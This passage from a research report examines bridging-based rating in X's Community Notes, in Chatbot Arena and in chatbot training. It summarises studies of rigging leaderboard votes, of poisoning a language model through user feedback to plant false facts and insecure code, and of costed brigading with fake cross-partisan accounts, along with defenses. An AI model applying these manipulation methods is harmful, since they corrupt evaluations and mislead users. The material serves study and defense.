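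The attacker can also change the favored model's rank by voting on comparisons between two other models, because Bradley-Terry fits all the scores together. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, used this in an idealized test. With 20,000 rigged votes, models rose by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only in the favored model's own comparisons. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found that a model can move by up to five places if 10% of votes are careless or hostile.

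Votes can change a model as well as a ranking. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a single user who could only write prompts and vote on the answers. They trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 examples, 10% of them from this user. When asked to choose between a true and a false statement about a made-up animal, the model picked the false one 5% of the time before training and up to 65% of the time afterward.

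The number of hostile examples mattered more than their share. With invented financial news, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 honest ones raised how often the model chose the false headline from 34% to 73%. This is evidence against the common assumption that a large user base dilutes the influence of a few bad actors.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts hardly appeared until half of the 10,000 examples were hostile, and even then they appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of answers. Hillel and colleagues call the effect under a second training method comparable, but they report only 11% for two-choice questions. They also used small models, and commercial developers may filter feedback in ways outsiders can't see.

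Birdwatch's original vote count also seems to have been easy to manipulate. *Modeling and Mitigating Online Misinformation* (2023) describes a study by Mujumdar and Kumar that found it vulnerable to hostile activity. Their reputation system, HawkEye, classified 500 tweets from early 2021 more accurately than Birdwatch did. *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023) cites research showing that motivated bad actors could manipulate Birdwatch. But Selvam and colleagues caution that the HawkEye results don't transfer to the bridging formula, which responds to votes quite differently.

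### The same votes under both rules

Suppose ten people from side L and ten from side R have rated a note. Nine of the L raters and three of the R raters found it helpful, which is 60% overall. Under Birdwatch's old rule, 30 more "helpful" votes from anyone would raise the note to the required 84%.

Under bridging, a brigade with accounts only on side L can raise L's approval to nearly 100% at most. R's approval is 30%, so the midpoint would be about 65%. A note needs a midpoint of about 74%, so L votes alone can't publish it. A brigade with accounts on both sides could publish it with 26 votes, slightly fewer than the old rule required.

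| What the brigade wants | Votes needed under the 84% rule | Votes needed under the bridging formula |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the note above, using L accounts only | 30 | No number is enough |
| Publish the note above, using accounts on both sides | 30 | 26 |
| Take down a note that all of 20 raters found helpful, using L accounts only | 4 | 3 |
| Take down a note that all of 200 raters found helpful, using L accounts only | 39 | 104 |

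These bridging figures are calculated with X's penalties and with the two sides at −0.5 and +0.5, but without X's extra safeguards. Bridging changes the kind of account that can cast the votes an attacker needs to publish a note, but it doesn't greatly increase the number of votes needed.

Bridging protects a note less well when a brigade wants to take it down. A published note needs support from both sides, so opponents only have to lower its approval on their own side. If the note has few ratings, three votes can do that. A note with many ratings is much safer than it would be under the old rule, because the brigade has to outnumber the honest raters on its own side. The need for support from both sides may help explain why the Telegram appeal against the Jacqueline Kennedy correction could have worked even though the subscribers probably leaned the same way. It also fits Laprevotte's simulation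 of X's system, in which one established account could suppress about a quarter of the notes it targeted.

### Accounts that pose as opponents

Coordinated accounts can create synthetic consensus without real supporters on both sides. Community Notes infers each account's side from its past ratings, whatever its owner believes. If accounts with very different rating histories all support one note, the formula treats this as agreement between the two sides.

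Selvam and colleagues tested whether an attacker could build such records. In their simulation, 100 accounts rated 100 notes each and ended up spread across most of the range of real raters. The team then counted how many extra ratings each real note less than two weeks old would need to reach the threshold of 0.40. The table shows the share that needed fewer than ten.

| Notes with a score below | Using positions the simulated accounts reached | Using a wider range that includes extreme real raters |
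|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (the "not helpful" threshold) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all unpublished scores) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

An attacker with fewer than ten accounts could therefore publish up to 10.7% of notes in the lower half, but none that raters had clearly rejected. Notes close to the threshold were much easier to push over it. Some of these may be good notes that lacked ratings, so the 31.6% doesn't measure how many bad notes an attacker could publish. Selvam and colleagues also found that a few hostile ratings could take down many published notes.

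Lifting one note would cost an estimated $30.50. Each of ten accounts needs a phone number, at $3 a month, and casting ten votes takes 50 cents' worth of time at California's minimum wage. The estimate leaves out the work of building the accounts' rating records. At the same five cents per rating, 100 ratings from each account would add $50. The attacker could spread these costs by reusing the accounts on other notes, although reuse makes the accounts easier to detect.

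The $30.50 isn't directly comparable with the $440 for Chatbot Arena, because it pays for a single note, while the $440 pays for the means to recognize a model and vote for it thousands of times. The $30.50 estimate also covers only the core formula, without the safeguards X adds to it. Once a note becomes public, it attracts more ratings, so honest contributors may soon vote a bad one back down. Four of the seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, which gives them an interest in showing that X can fix the problem, but also unusual knowledge of how the system runs.

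### When a "not helpful" vote raises the score

Selvam and colleagues also proved that marking a note "not helpful" can raise its score. This is possible because a note's score is the height at position zero of a line fitted to raters' positions and ratings.

Suppose 20 raters at −0.5 have all marked a note helpful, and nobody else has rated it. The formula attributes most of their support to their side, so the line slopes down from them towards zero. Its height at zero is the note's score, 0.24. Then someone further out on the same side, at −1, marks the note "not helpful". If the note mainly appealed to that side, this person should have liked it even more than the others. The new rating pulls the line down at −1, and like a seesaw it rises at zero, which raises the score to 0.28. A "helpful" vote from the same person would have raised it only to 0.25.

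This happens only when the existing raters sit close together on one side and the new rater is further out in the same direction. X still wouldn't publish the note in this example, because it requires "helpful" ratings from both sides. But if a developer used the formula as a reward without that requirement, a dislike could raise an answer's reward. Kim and colleagues' monotonicity axiom is meant to rule out this kind of behavior.

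### Honest raters and hostile ones

Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, studied how often the formula makes mistakes across a whole system. Real ratings can't show this because nobody knows how helpful each note truly is, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters. They gave each note a true helpfulness and slant, and each rater a true leniency and side. They then generated about 1.84 million ratings with the equation that Community Notes assumes, matching X's data on the number of ratings per note and the mix of "helpful" and "not helpful". Finally, they ran X's public code on these ratings and compared its decisions with the notes' true helpfulness.

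The paper reports two main error rates. The suppression rate is the share of truly helpful notes that go unpublished, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are not truly helpful enough. When 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, these rates were 1.3% and 7%. With realistic gaps in the data, both rose to 30–40% in the baseline setting, even though every rater was honest.

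Honest but biased raters increased the error rates. Suppression passed 80% when raters differed widely in leniency, and pollution reached almost 80% when the notes were sharply polarized. Both errors rose when raters preferred to rate notes from their own side, and fell when they preferred notes from the other side.

The errors may be less serious than these rates suggest, because a note that falls just short of the threshold counts as a full error. In the baseline setting, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. The suppressed notes are a more serious problem, since readers never see them.

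Truong and colleagues then added bad raters, who marked down notes that they recognized as helpful. These raters didn't need to coordinate. If they marked down every helpful note, the system published only unhelpful notes once they made up about 12% of all raters.

Other bad raters attacked only notes with one slant. When they made up about 20% of raters, they suppressed all the helpful notes on that side and left the other side's notes almost untouched. The system published around 1% of the targeted notes, down from around 20%. When raters were polarized or chose notes by side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes by making up between 5% and 19% of all raters.

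X filters out raters who often disagree with the final verdicts. The filter caught many attackers when there were few of them, but once they reached about 12%, they had shifted the verdicts enough that it could no longer identify them.

The data Truong and colleagues used included about 1.15 million raters on X, so even 5% would be nearly 58,000 accounts. Few groups could recruit that many. But contributors choose what to rate, so a much smaller group could still supply 5% of the ratings on a particular note. That group would find it harder to defeat the filter, because the filter depends on verdicts across the whole system. The simulation also assumed a single line of disagreement and treated notes as published based on their score and slant, so it doesn't measure how well X's other safeguards would work.

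### Defenses and what they cost

The most promising defense stops attackers from choosing which notes to rate. X asks some contributors to rate particular notes and now recalculates each note's score using only these solicited ratings. If the result differs too much from the ordinary score, X doesn't publish the note. Selvam and colleagues calculate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, which would raise the cost of an attack from $30 to about $3,000.

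Everyone can still rate freely, so Selvam and colleagues expect little loss of speed or access. But X could hold back a good note if the people who answer its requests differ from those who rate unprompted. The check can also only block notes, so it can't restore one that coordinated voters have suppressed.

X also looks for groups of accounts whose ratings match suspiciously often, and can ignore their votes or recalculate scores without them. This works best against an attacker who uses the same accounts repeatedly. It probably risks excluding honest people who follow the same subjects and think alike. Another check recalculates a note's score without the most active 0.1% of raters, and makes the note wait for more ratings if the score drops too low.

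Requiring at least four "helpful" ratings from each side stops a one-sided crowd from publishing a note. The requirement does little against synthetic consensus, because an attacker who has built records on both sides already meets it. It can also delay a good note that one side hasn't yet seen.

Other measures improve security but reduce participation. Stricter identity checks make accounts more expensive but exclude some honest contributors. Puzzles that block bots slow everyone down, and a higher threshold for showing notes leaves more posts without one. Adding more kinds of disagreement to the formula would make records harder to fake, but the program might then treat differences in tone or humor as political ones.

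Chatbot Arena faces similar choices. Huang and colleagues recommend logins, limits on voting and tests for unusual voting patterns, but an attacker can look normal by voting in line with the public ranking. The site could expose such attackers by publishing a slightly altered ranking. Larger changes would catch more attackers but make the ranking less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes that contradicted past results, but their best attacks still raised a model by at least six places.

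#### Giving careful raters more influence

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, change the formula itself. The standard version gives every rater equal influence on a note's score after accounting for sides. They add one number per rater, ρ_u, for how closely that person's ratings follow the quality of notes:

rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u · i_n + f_u · f_n

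The program estimates ρ_u for each rater from their whole rating history, and the values average 1. A rater who votes only by party or at random gets a low value and has little influence on scores. In a fit to 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election, the typical rater had almost exactly the standard influence, while the lowest 1% had less than half of it.

Goyal and colleagues found that a more obvious method, trusting raters whose votes are easy to predict, gives extra weight to strong partisans because their votes are the most predictable.

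The new formula needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard formula's accuracy on heavily rated notes. Accuracy here meant closeness to each formula's own later estimates, so a formula that settled quickly on a wrong answer would also score well. But in separate tests on artificial data with known answers, the new formula came closer to the truth than the standard one at every share of bad raters tried.

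Goyal and colleagues also simulated 100 groups, each trying to suppress popular notes from the opposite side. The new formula reduced the movement in the targeted scores by 8.2% with ten attackers per group and by 38.8% with 40, so most of the attack's effect remained. The simulated attackers had good records from honest rating, and a patient attacker could earn influence the same way before using it. A large enough group could also shift the scores that the program uses to judge everyone. Some people will object to unequal votes in principle. Goyal and colleagues reply that the system is pooling information, not holding an election, and that a rater who spots a flaw early will regain influence if others come to agree.

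### What an AI lab could use

An AI lab that pays for ratings can choose who rates every answer, whereas X can do this for only part of its ratings. Suppose the lab sends each answer to 20 randomly chosen raters, ten from each side, and an attacker controls 5% of the raters on both sides. The attacker would get one of the 20 places on average, and five or more on only about one answer in 400, and couldn't choose which answer. The lab can then use simple quotas to require minimum support from each side.

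Assigned raters should also weaken the attack that Hillel and colleagues describe. The honest examples in their experiment were mostly about other subjects, so they did little to contradict the attacker. If 19 other people rate the same answer and it contains a false claim, they can outvote the attacker. But this protection disappears if the lab also trains on thumbs-up votes from its chatbot, where users write their own prompts and nobody else rates the result. The lab could instead use those votes to choose which answers to send to assigned raters.

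A lab also has the advantage that it can keep its ratings and formula private. X publishes its code, and its ratings after 48 hours, so attackers can estimate where their accounts stand. But secrecy would mean outsiders couldn't check the lab's decisions, as Buterin checked X's when a note on a Chinese official's post disappeared. It also wouldn't stop raters who know each other from agreeing on how to vote.

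Some of X's defenses would need changes. Under random assignment, any two raters have few answers in common, so a lab would have to give raters some of the same answers to detect coordination. For quality weighting, it could include answers whose accuracy experts had already checked, since raters couldn't change the experts' verdicts by voting together.

The lab would also need a reliable way to tell which side each rater is on. Asking raters for their party is quick, but they can easily lie. Inferring their side from past ratings is safer because faking a rating history takes work. If the lab can group raters reliably, it can score answers by each side's approval rate and avoid the odd case in which a "not helpful" vote raises the score.

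One-sided suppression would remain a problem. If all of the attacker's raters are on side L and make up 10% of that side, three or more of them will be among the ten L raters on about 7% of answers. If they reject an answer that everyone else approves of, its max-min score would fall from 100% to 70% or less. Training would then favor a blander answer with 80% approval on both sides.

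## Whether agreed content is accurate, and which divisions the score sees

Honest raters on both sides of a dispute can agree on something false, and only outside checks can show how often this happens on Community Notes.

### Expert checks of published notes

In April 2024, a team led from the University of California San Diego published a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines in the medical journal JAMA. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes the method. Reviewers, including an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, graded a random sample of 205 notes from the year beginning in December 2022. They found 97% accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% (one note) inaccurate. They had agreed on accuracy in 96% of cases before resolving their differences. About half of the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed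 studies, and 7% relied on sources such as blogs and tabloids.

This is a very good result on a divisive subject. But the sample came from 657 notes attached to vaccine posts, according to The Washington Times (2024), so it apparently covers only notes that X had published. Without a sample of rejected notes, we can't tell how much of the accuracy came from bridging, because almost any selection rule would have done well if 95% of all proposed vaccine notes were accurate.

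Some evidence suggests that contributors were fairly accurate before bridging. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub et al., 2022) matched 2,208 tweets from the Birdwatch pilot with claims that professional fact-checkers had judged. In most settings the crowd's verdicts were comparable to the experts', and contributors sometimes reached them far sooner. But the crowd gave no consistent answer on some topics, and contributors showed a marked bias when judging the quality of sources on some political topics. In a test on 75 tweets with known matches, hired workers found the right match for 63, so some apparent disagreements between the crowd and the experts may come from comparing different claims.

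Community Notes contributors also rely partly on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) found links to fact-checking organizations in 7% of notes rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful. Raters generally scored notes with these links higher, but were also more likely to complain that the notes' sources were missing or unreliable.

*Beyond the Crowd* reports less encouraging results. It used language models to check, in order, whether a health note's evidence was relevant, whether the note represented its sources faithfully, and whether it helped readers. Only 73% of the notes that Community Notes raters had found helpful passed all three checks. The study concludes that raters often mistake fluent writing for accuracy.

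The 27% of notes that failed were not necessarily all false. A true note can fail because a language model rates its source as irrelevant or its wording as unhelpful. A true note can also misdescribe the source it cites, which few raters will notice unless they follow the link.

### What readers never see

Published notes can be highly accurate even if X holds back many other accurate ones. The extra notes from Laprevotte's precedent rule may be examples, but raters judged only their helpfulness, and no expert graded their accuracy.

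Contributors can write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but X's rules don't allow such notes, even accurate ones, to reach the public. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) studied what this leaves out by collecting posts that users had asked X's chatbot, Grok, to verify in January and February 2026. Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of these posts and judged 51.4% of them true. X displayed notes on only 7.0% of the posts Grok judged false and 1.6% of those it judged true. Contributors had written 2,981 notes confirming posts in the wider sample, but X could show none of them.

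Grok's verdicts are a rough standard. Wack and Warren cite a test on 188 posts in which Grok's verdict matched a professional fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A note on a post judged true isn't necessarily wrong, since a true statement can mislead by leaving something out.

For a chatbot, confirming true claims matters as much as correcting false ones. A reward model trained only on published notes would have many examples of both sides agreeing that a post is misleading, but none of them agreeing that it is right. Adding the ratings of confirming notes would help only partly, because those ratings often reflect whether a note was needed rather than whether it was true. Twitter stopped assigning statuses to these notes for a time in 2022 because raters often marked them unhelpful on the grounds that the tweet didn't need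 a note.

### Raters who anticipate the verdict

Agreement between opponents is good evidence of accuracy only if they judge independently. Suppose half of all claims are true, and each side approves 80% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones. Approval from one side makes a claim 73% likely to be true. Approval from both raises this to 88% if they judge independently, but leaves it at 73% if the second side copies the first.

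Community Notes gives contributors a reason to copy. Since September 2022, the right to write notes has depended on a score called Rating Impact, which rises when someone's rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, compared ratings before and after October 1 of that year:

- The share of raters on the smaller side of the main disagreement fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained were closer to the middle.
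- Among 1,202 people active in both periods, the match between rater and note became a weaker guide to how they rated. The correlation fell from 0.79 to 0.53.
- Raters on the smaller side moved away from controversial notes, which fell as a share of their ratings by 7.5 percentage points relative to everyone else.
- The share of posts whose first note became helpful rose from about 6% to 20% on uncontroversial topics, but only from 6% to 13% on controversial ones.

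Alimohammadi and colleagues think that minority raters were guessing the verdict and voting accordingly. Their comparison can't prove this, because around the same time Twitter also relaxed its standard for helpful notes, began showing notes to all US users in October, and changed owners at the end of that month. People who had been rating before the rule moved further towards the majority than newcomers did, which fits the explanation, but the difference was small.

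*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* found rater positions converging earlier in 2022 and, more optimistically, interprets this as a fall in polarization. But rater factors alone can't show whether people have become fairer or have learned to predict the outcome. The difference matters for accuracy because only people who have become fairer still provide independent evidence.

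Alimohammadi and colleagues describe the incentive with a simple model:

rating = ρ × own judgment + (1 − ρ) × expected verdict

Here ρ is between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as a note becomes more controversial. If someone privately thinks a note is not helpful (0), expects it to be rated helpful (1), and has a ρ of 0.5, they will rate it "somewhat helpful" (0.5). The team proved that if everyone reports their own judgment, the note intercepts approach the notes' true helpfulness as the numbers of raters and notes grow. If people shift their ratings towards the verdict they expect, at least one note's score approaches the wrong value, and collecting more ratings won't correct it. Moderate members of the minority also look like members of the majority, so the system underestimates how many people disagree.

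Their proposed correction judges raters by consistency instead of agreement, in two stages:

1. Fit the usual model, and measure how much each person's ratings vary around its predictions.
2. Fit the model again, weighting each rater by 1 divided by the variance of those errors. Someone with half the variance gets twice the weight.

A person who regularly disagrees with the majority keeps their influence as long as their disagreement is predictable. On ratings from July 2023 to June 2024, this approach lowered the average error in predicting the next week's ratings by 5.7% and the median error by 28%.

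But better predictions of ratings don't necessarily mean more accurate notes. Goyal and colleagues found that trusting predictable raters gives extra weight to strong partisans, and this correction could well have the same fault. The proof that it works also assumes that people already report what they think. An AI lab could avoid creating the incentive by not basing raters' pay or dismissal on whether they matched the final score.

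### Why controversial subjects lose

In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues tested bridging on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook. A simple version raised the quality of the websites among the top-ranked links, but it could also push down links about controversial topics. Both results are plausible because people on opposite sides rarely approve of the same article about abortion, however good it is.

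Community Notes has a similar pattern. Andreou and Sirivianos (*Two Fault Lines*, 2026) fitted the bridging model to 212.9 million ratings and sorted some of the notes into topics by keyword. Here, a topic's "political division" is the average distance of its notes from the neutral point on the main line of disagreement.

| Topic | Political division | Share of notes published |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and fraud | 0.27 | 27.2% |
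| AI and technology | 0.28 | 21.7% |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.31 | 12.6% |
| COVID-19 and vaccines | 0.44 | 9.0% |
| Climate | 0.48 | 8.7% |
| Elections | 0.50 | 7.4% |
| Immigration | 0.53 | 6.7% |
| Israel and Gaza | 0.40 | 6.3% |

The Facebook study suggests taking topic into account when bridging, for example by ranking each item only against others on the same subject. Suppose a feed has ten places, there are plenty of recipes that 90% of each side likes, and the best articles on immigration get 55% approval from the less favorable side. If all items are ranked together, recipes fill all ten places. If the platform reserves three places for immigration, they go to the three immigration articles with the most cross-party approval.

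This keeps difficult topics visible, but someone has to define the topics and decide how many places each should get. It also promotes the best available item on a topic even when that item is poor.

Much of this problem disappears if a developer training a chatbot only compares answers to the same question. An answer about immigration with 55% approval still wins if the other answers get 40%. The problem returns if the developer compares raw scores across questions, or if the model can raise its score by moving an answer to a safer subject.

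### A second line of disagreement

X's formula places every rater on one line of disagreement. Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one line is enough by hiding some ratings and predicting them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error was 0.377 with no line and 0.309 with one. A second line lowered it to 0.290, but a third lowered it only to 0.289.

They interpret the first line as left versus right and the second as trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news. Notes about COVID-19 and Ukraine lie furthest out on the second line. Notes about immigration divide people strongly on the first line but hardly at all on the second.

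The second line could have been a side effect of who rates which topics. To check, Andreou and Sirivianos estimated raters' positions from eight other topics and used them to predict ratings of COVID-19 and Ukraine notes. A second position improved these predictions more than the first did, so it seems to measure something about raters that holds across topics. The second line's name is less certain, because the second line in this test matched both lines in the main analysis equally weakly, and part of the second line may reflect region, language or how generously people rate.

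#### What one line leaves out

Suppose half the raters on each political side trust health agencies. A vaccine note gets 95% approval from those who trust the agencies and 35% from those who don't, so its approval is 65% on both the left and the right. The formula scores it the same as a note that 65% of every group approves of, and that is below the 74% or so needed for publication.

If only 10% of each side distrusts the agencies, approval rises to 89% on both sides. That is enough to publish the note, even though the distrustful group likes it no better than before. Groups defined by something other than politics, like the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, can still be outvoted as in an ordinary vote count.

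X's publication decisions show how much this second kind of division matters. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and divided raters least politically. X published 71.5% of those that also divided raters least in the second way, and 11.7% of those that divided them most in that way.

Adding a second line to the formula wouldn't by itself publish more of these notes. Their intercepts were low whether the model had one line or two, and some may be worse notes. A second line would show that people at one end of it support them, but X would still have to decide how to use that information. It could require agreement across both lines, which would be stricter than the present rule, or accept agreement across either, which would be looser. On vaccines, the stricter rule would probably hold back a larger number of accurate notes, because people who doubt the medical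 evidence would have more power to block them.

### Other countries and everyday questions

The main line appears to be broadly political outside the United States too. In a 13-country study by Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, cited by Andreou and Sirivianos, X's rater factor tracked left-right position and, in part, hostility to elites. But this shared line may capture a country's own disputes poorly. Notes in Greek script divided raters less than average on the main line and more than average on the second. X runs separate models for some regions and languages, but none of them decided the status of any of the 149 published Greek notes.

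A more basic problem in small language communities is a lack of raters. Greek notes had a median of 19 ratings, compared with 37 worldwide, and X published 7.8% of them, compared with 10.9% of all notes. After Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, the Greek publication rate rose to 11.7%. Of the ten language groups they examined, only Hindi stayed below the worldwide rate. They recommend recruiting more raters in these languages. Lowering the threshold would be risky, since a small pool of raters would be the easiest for a coordinated group to take over.

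The most active people also have a large say in where the line runs. The top 10% of raters cast 61.5% of the ratings.

*Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that outside politics, the line may have little to do with viewpoints, because the formula picks up whatever best explains differences in how people vote. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) warns that grouping users by what they post can also go wrong, because it may separate those who write about, say, Polish cinema from those who don't, even though the two groups don't disagree about anything.

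If an AI lab fits the formula to ratings of everything its chatbot writes, most of it code, recipes and travel plans, the main division it finds might be between people who like long answers and people who like short ones. Bridging would then reward answers that both groups accept. If each group had the same mix of parties, a partisan answer could score well by pleasing the larger party, as it would under a plain vote. This follows from how the formula works, but showing how often it happens would require data on chatbot ratings.

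A lab could avoid this by estimating raters' sides from political questions only, or by asking people where they stand on the issue, as Stray and colleagues did. It may have no reason to use bridging for a request to fix a spreadsheet.

### Mistakes that both sides share

Bridging scores answers by agreement, so it can't filter out a mistake that is common on both sides. Many people on the left and right wrongly believe that humans use only a tenth of their brains. If a chatbot confirmed this, both sides might approve, and the score would reward the error.

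Its supporters reply that political opponents have a strong motive to catch each other's mistakes. A false note that helps the left needs approval from raters on the right who would like to see it fail. The vaccine study supports this argument, because almost all the notes that passed were accurate even though the subject was bitterly disputed. But the same motive leads people to reject accurate notes that hurt their side, which may be one reason so few notes on immigration are published.

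A motive to find errors also isn't enough if raters don't check. If *Beyond the Crowd* is right that raters mistake fluency for accuracy, opponents will miss errors they could have found by opening a link. Rating Impact weakens the motive, since a rater who objects to a note that everyone else seems to like will lose points if it passes. Where neither party has anything at stake, as with most scam warnings, nobody has a partisan reason to look for errors.

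Agreement might also reward vagueness, because people can read what they like into an unclear statement. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) tested this on four Polis consultations, scoring each statement by max-min agreement between two groups. More ambiguous statements scored no higher, and in some consultations they scored lower. However, ordinary participants wrote those statements, and a language model trained to maximize agreement might behave differently.

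The reply therefore holds up fairly well on disputed facts for the notes that get published. The objection about shared mistakes remains open, because none of these studies was designed to sample claims that both sides get wrong. Before training a model, a lab could test that objection by collecting common misconceptions with no political slant, showing raters on both sides a correct and an incorrect answer to each, and counting how often the incorrect answer gets the higher bridging score.

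## Surveys of which AI answers both sides approve

Most evidence on bridging concerns short corrections to other people's posts. PARETO, a dataset that Stray and colleagues released in May 2026, is closer to what a developer would need. It contains ratings of chatbot answers to political questions from people who had first stated their own position. The results show which answers people approve of, but not how training on that approval would change a model or how well the signal would withstand brigading, because nobody trained a model on the ratings for the study or tried to manipulate them.

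### How the PARETO study worked

The team chose 20 issues, such as abortion, gun control and taxes on the wealthy, on which Americans disagree mainly about values. They divided people into two sides on each issue using one question closely based on established surveys. For example, people who said abortion should be legal in all or most cases were on one side, and people who said it should be illegal in all or most cases were on the other, whatever their party.

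Almost all of the 200 prompts, ten per issue, came from lightly edited Reddit posts. Two prompts on each issue were neutral, and the rest leaned mildly or strongly towards one side. One of them asked, "Why isn't affirmative action racist?" For every prompt, the team generated eight answers of about 150 words, or 1,600 in all:

- five default answers, from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick, with no instructions about politics
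- two one-sided answers from GPT-5.4, one arguing for each side
- one balanced answer, also from GPT-5.4, which condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and closed without taking a side

Each of the 7,434 US participants got four issues at random. For each issue, they gave their position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about the answer, for a total of 208,152 ratings. The main results use ratings of the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree".

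### What both sides approved of

| Answer | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Issues on which it won under maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 of 20 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
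| GPT, conservative argument | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal argument | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |

The balanced answers won on 60% of the issues. Grok's default answers were just as even on average, but both sides liked them less.

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, a fairly low bar since 0.5 is neutral. Each score is also an average over ten prompts, so some individual questions may have had no answer that did this well. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and hate speech, but did less well on abortion and healthcare.

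On average, people approved of a balanced answer only slightly less than an argument for their own side. Approval fell by about 0.06 in both groups, a drop of less than 10%. But it fell by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on cutting police funding. Stray and colleagues attribute these larger drops to people who objected to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "there are not two sides of this coin".

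A plain average would also have picked the balanced answers. With equal numbers of raters on each side, they average 0.685, ahead of Claude's default answers at 0.67. On these figures, GPT's default answers would overtake them only if liberals made up more than about 73% of raters. Bridging would therefore change the overall winner only if one side heavily outnumbered the other, although it could matter more on a divisive issue like abortion. Plain averaging also did well partly because participants rated answers to other people's questions, so the models couldn't tailor their answers to the raters.

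The team also got the balanced answers without any training, by having GPT-5.4 argue both sides and then combine the arguments. This raised the model's conservative score from 0.60 to 0.68 and lowered its liberal score from 0.72 to 0.69. A model trained on bridging scores would need to beat this method to justify its much higher cost.

### Which way the default answers leaned

The default answers of four of the five models did better with liberals than with conservatives, by margins from 0.06 for Claude to 0.12 for GPT. But the lean varied by issue, and most of the models did better with conservatives on school vouchers and hate speech. Grok's average gap was close to zero because it did better with liberals on abortion and universal basic income but better with conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes. People also gave lower scores when prompts were politically charged, especially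 to default answers.

How far newer models seem to lean depends heavily on the test. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reported a Washington Post test in which GPT-5.5 gave only the left-leaning argument 80% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so 43% of the time. But the instructions limited answers to 30 words, which leaves little room for a second argument. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?* reran the test without those instructions, and GPT-5.5's figure fell to 34%. When the author also dropped questions on which too few Democrats or Republicans held the position the test assigned to their side, GPT-5.5's figure fell to 16% and Claude's to zero.

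An answer can mention both sides and still lean to one of them. In the same rerun, AI judges placed 67% of GPT-5.5's answers to the remaining questions at least slightly left of center, compared with 16% of Claude's.

Which answers seem balanced also depends on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 issues in Swedish politics. Most of the models were near the middle of the Swedish parties. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. An answer that sounds liberal in Texas may be unremarkable in Stockholm, so a developer who trains a model on American ratings would be applying American ideas of balance to users elsewhere.

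### Issues that don't follow the left-right line

Stray and colleagues also looked for the main dimensions along which participants' positions varied. The largest ran from liberal to conservative, but the second accounted for almost as much of the variation. Positions on labor unions and the death penalty aligned more closely with the second. The data are limited because each person answered only four of the 20 questions, but even on those four, most people took a mix of liberal and conservative positions.

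Dividing raters by party can therefore hide a disagreement about unions, just as placing raters on a single line, as Community Notes does, can hide a split over trust in health agencies. Asking people where they stand on each issue avoids the problem, but a developer would need a suitable question for every controversy that users might raise, including new ones.

### Asking people to judge slant

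Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, asked people whether AI answers favored a party, not whether they approved of the answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers in pairs to 10,007 Americans, who made 180,126 judgments. According to Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, people saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in the models of seven of the eight companies, and Republicans saw a stronger one in all eight. The Democrats' view is fairly good evidence of a real lean, because they had little partisan reason to report one.

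Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that when the team tested newer models in late summer 2025, people placed Grok furthest to the left. In PARETO, a later version of Grok had almost no average lean. The model, the questions and the measure had all changed, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

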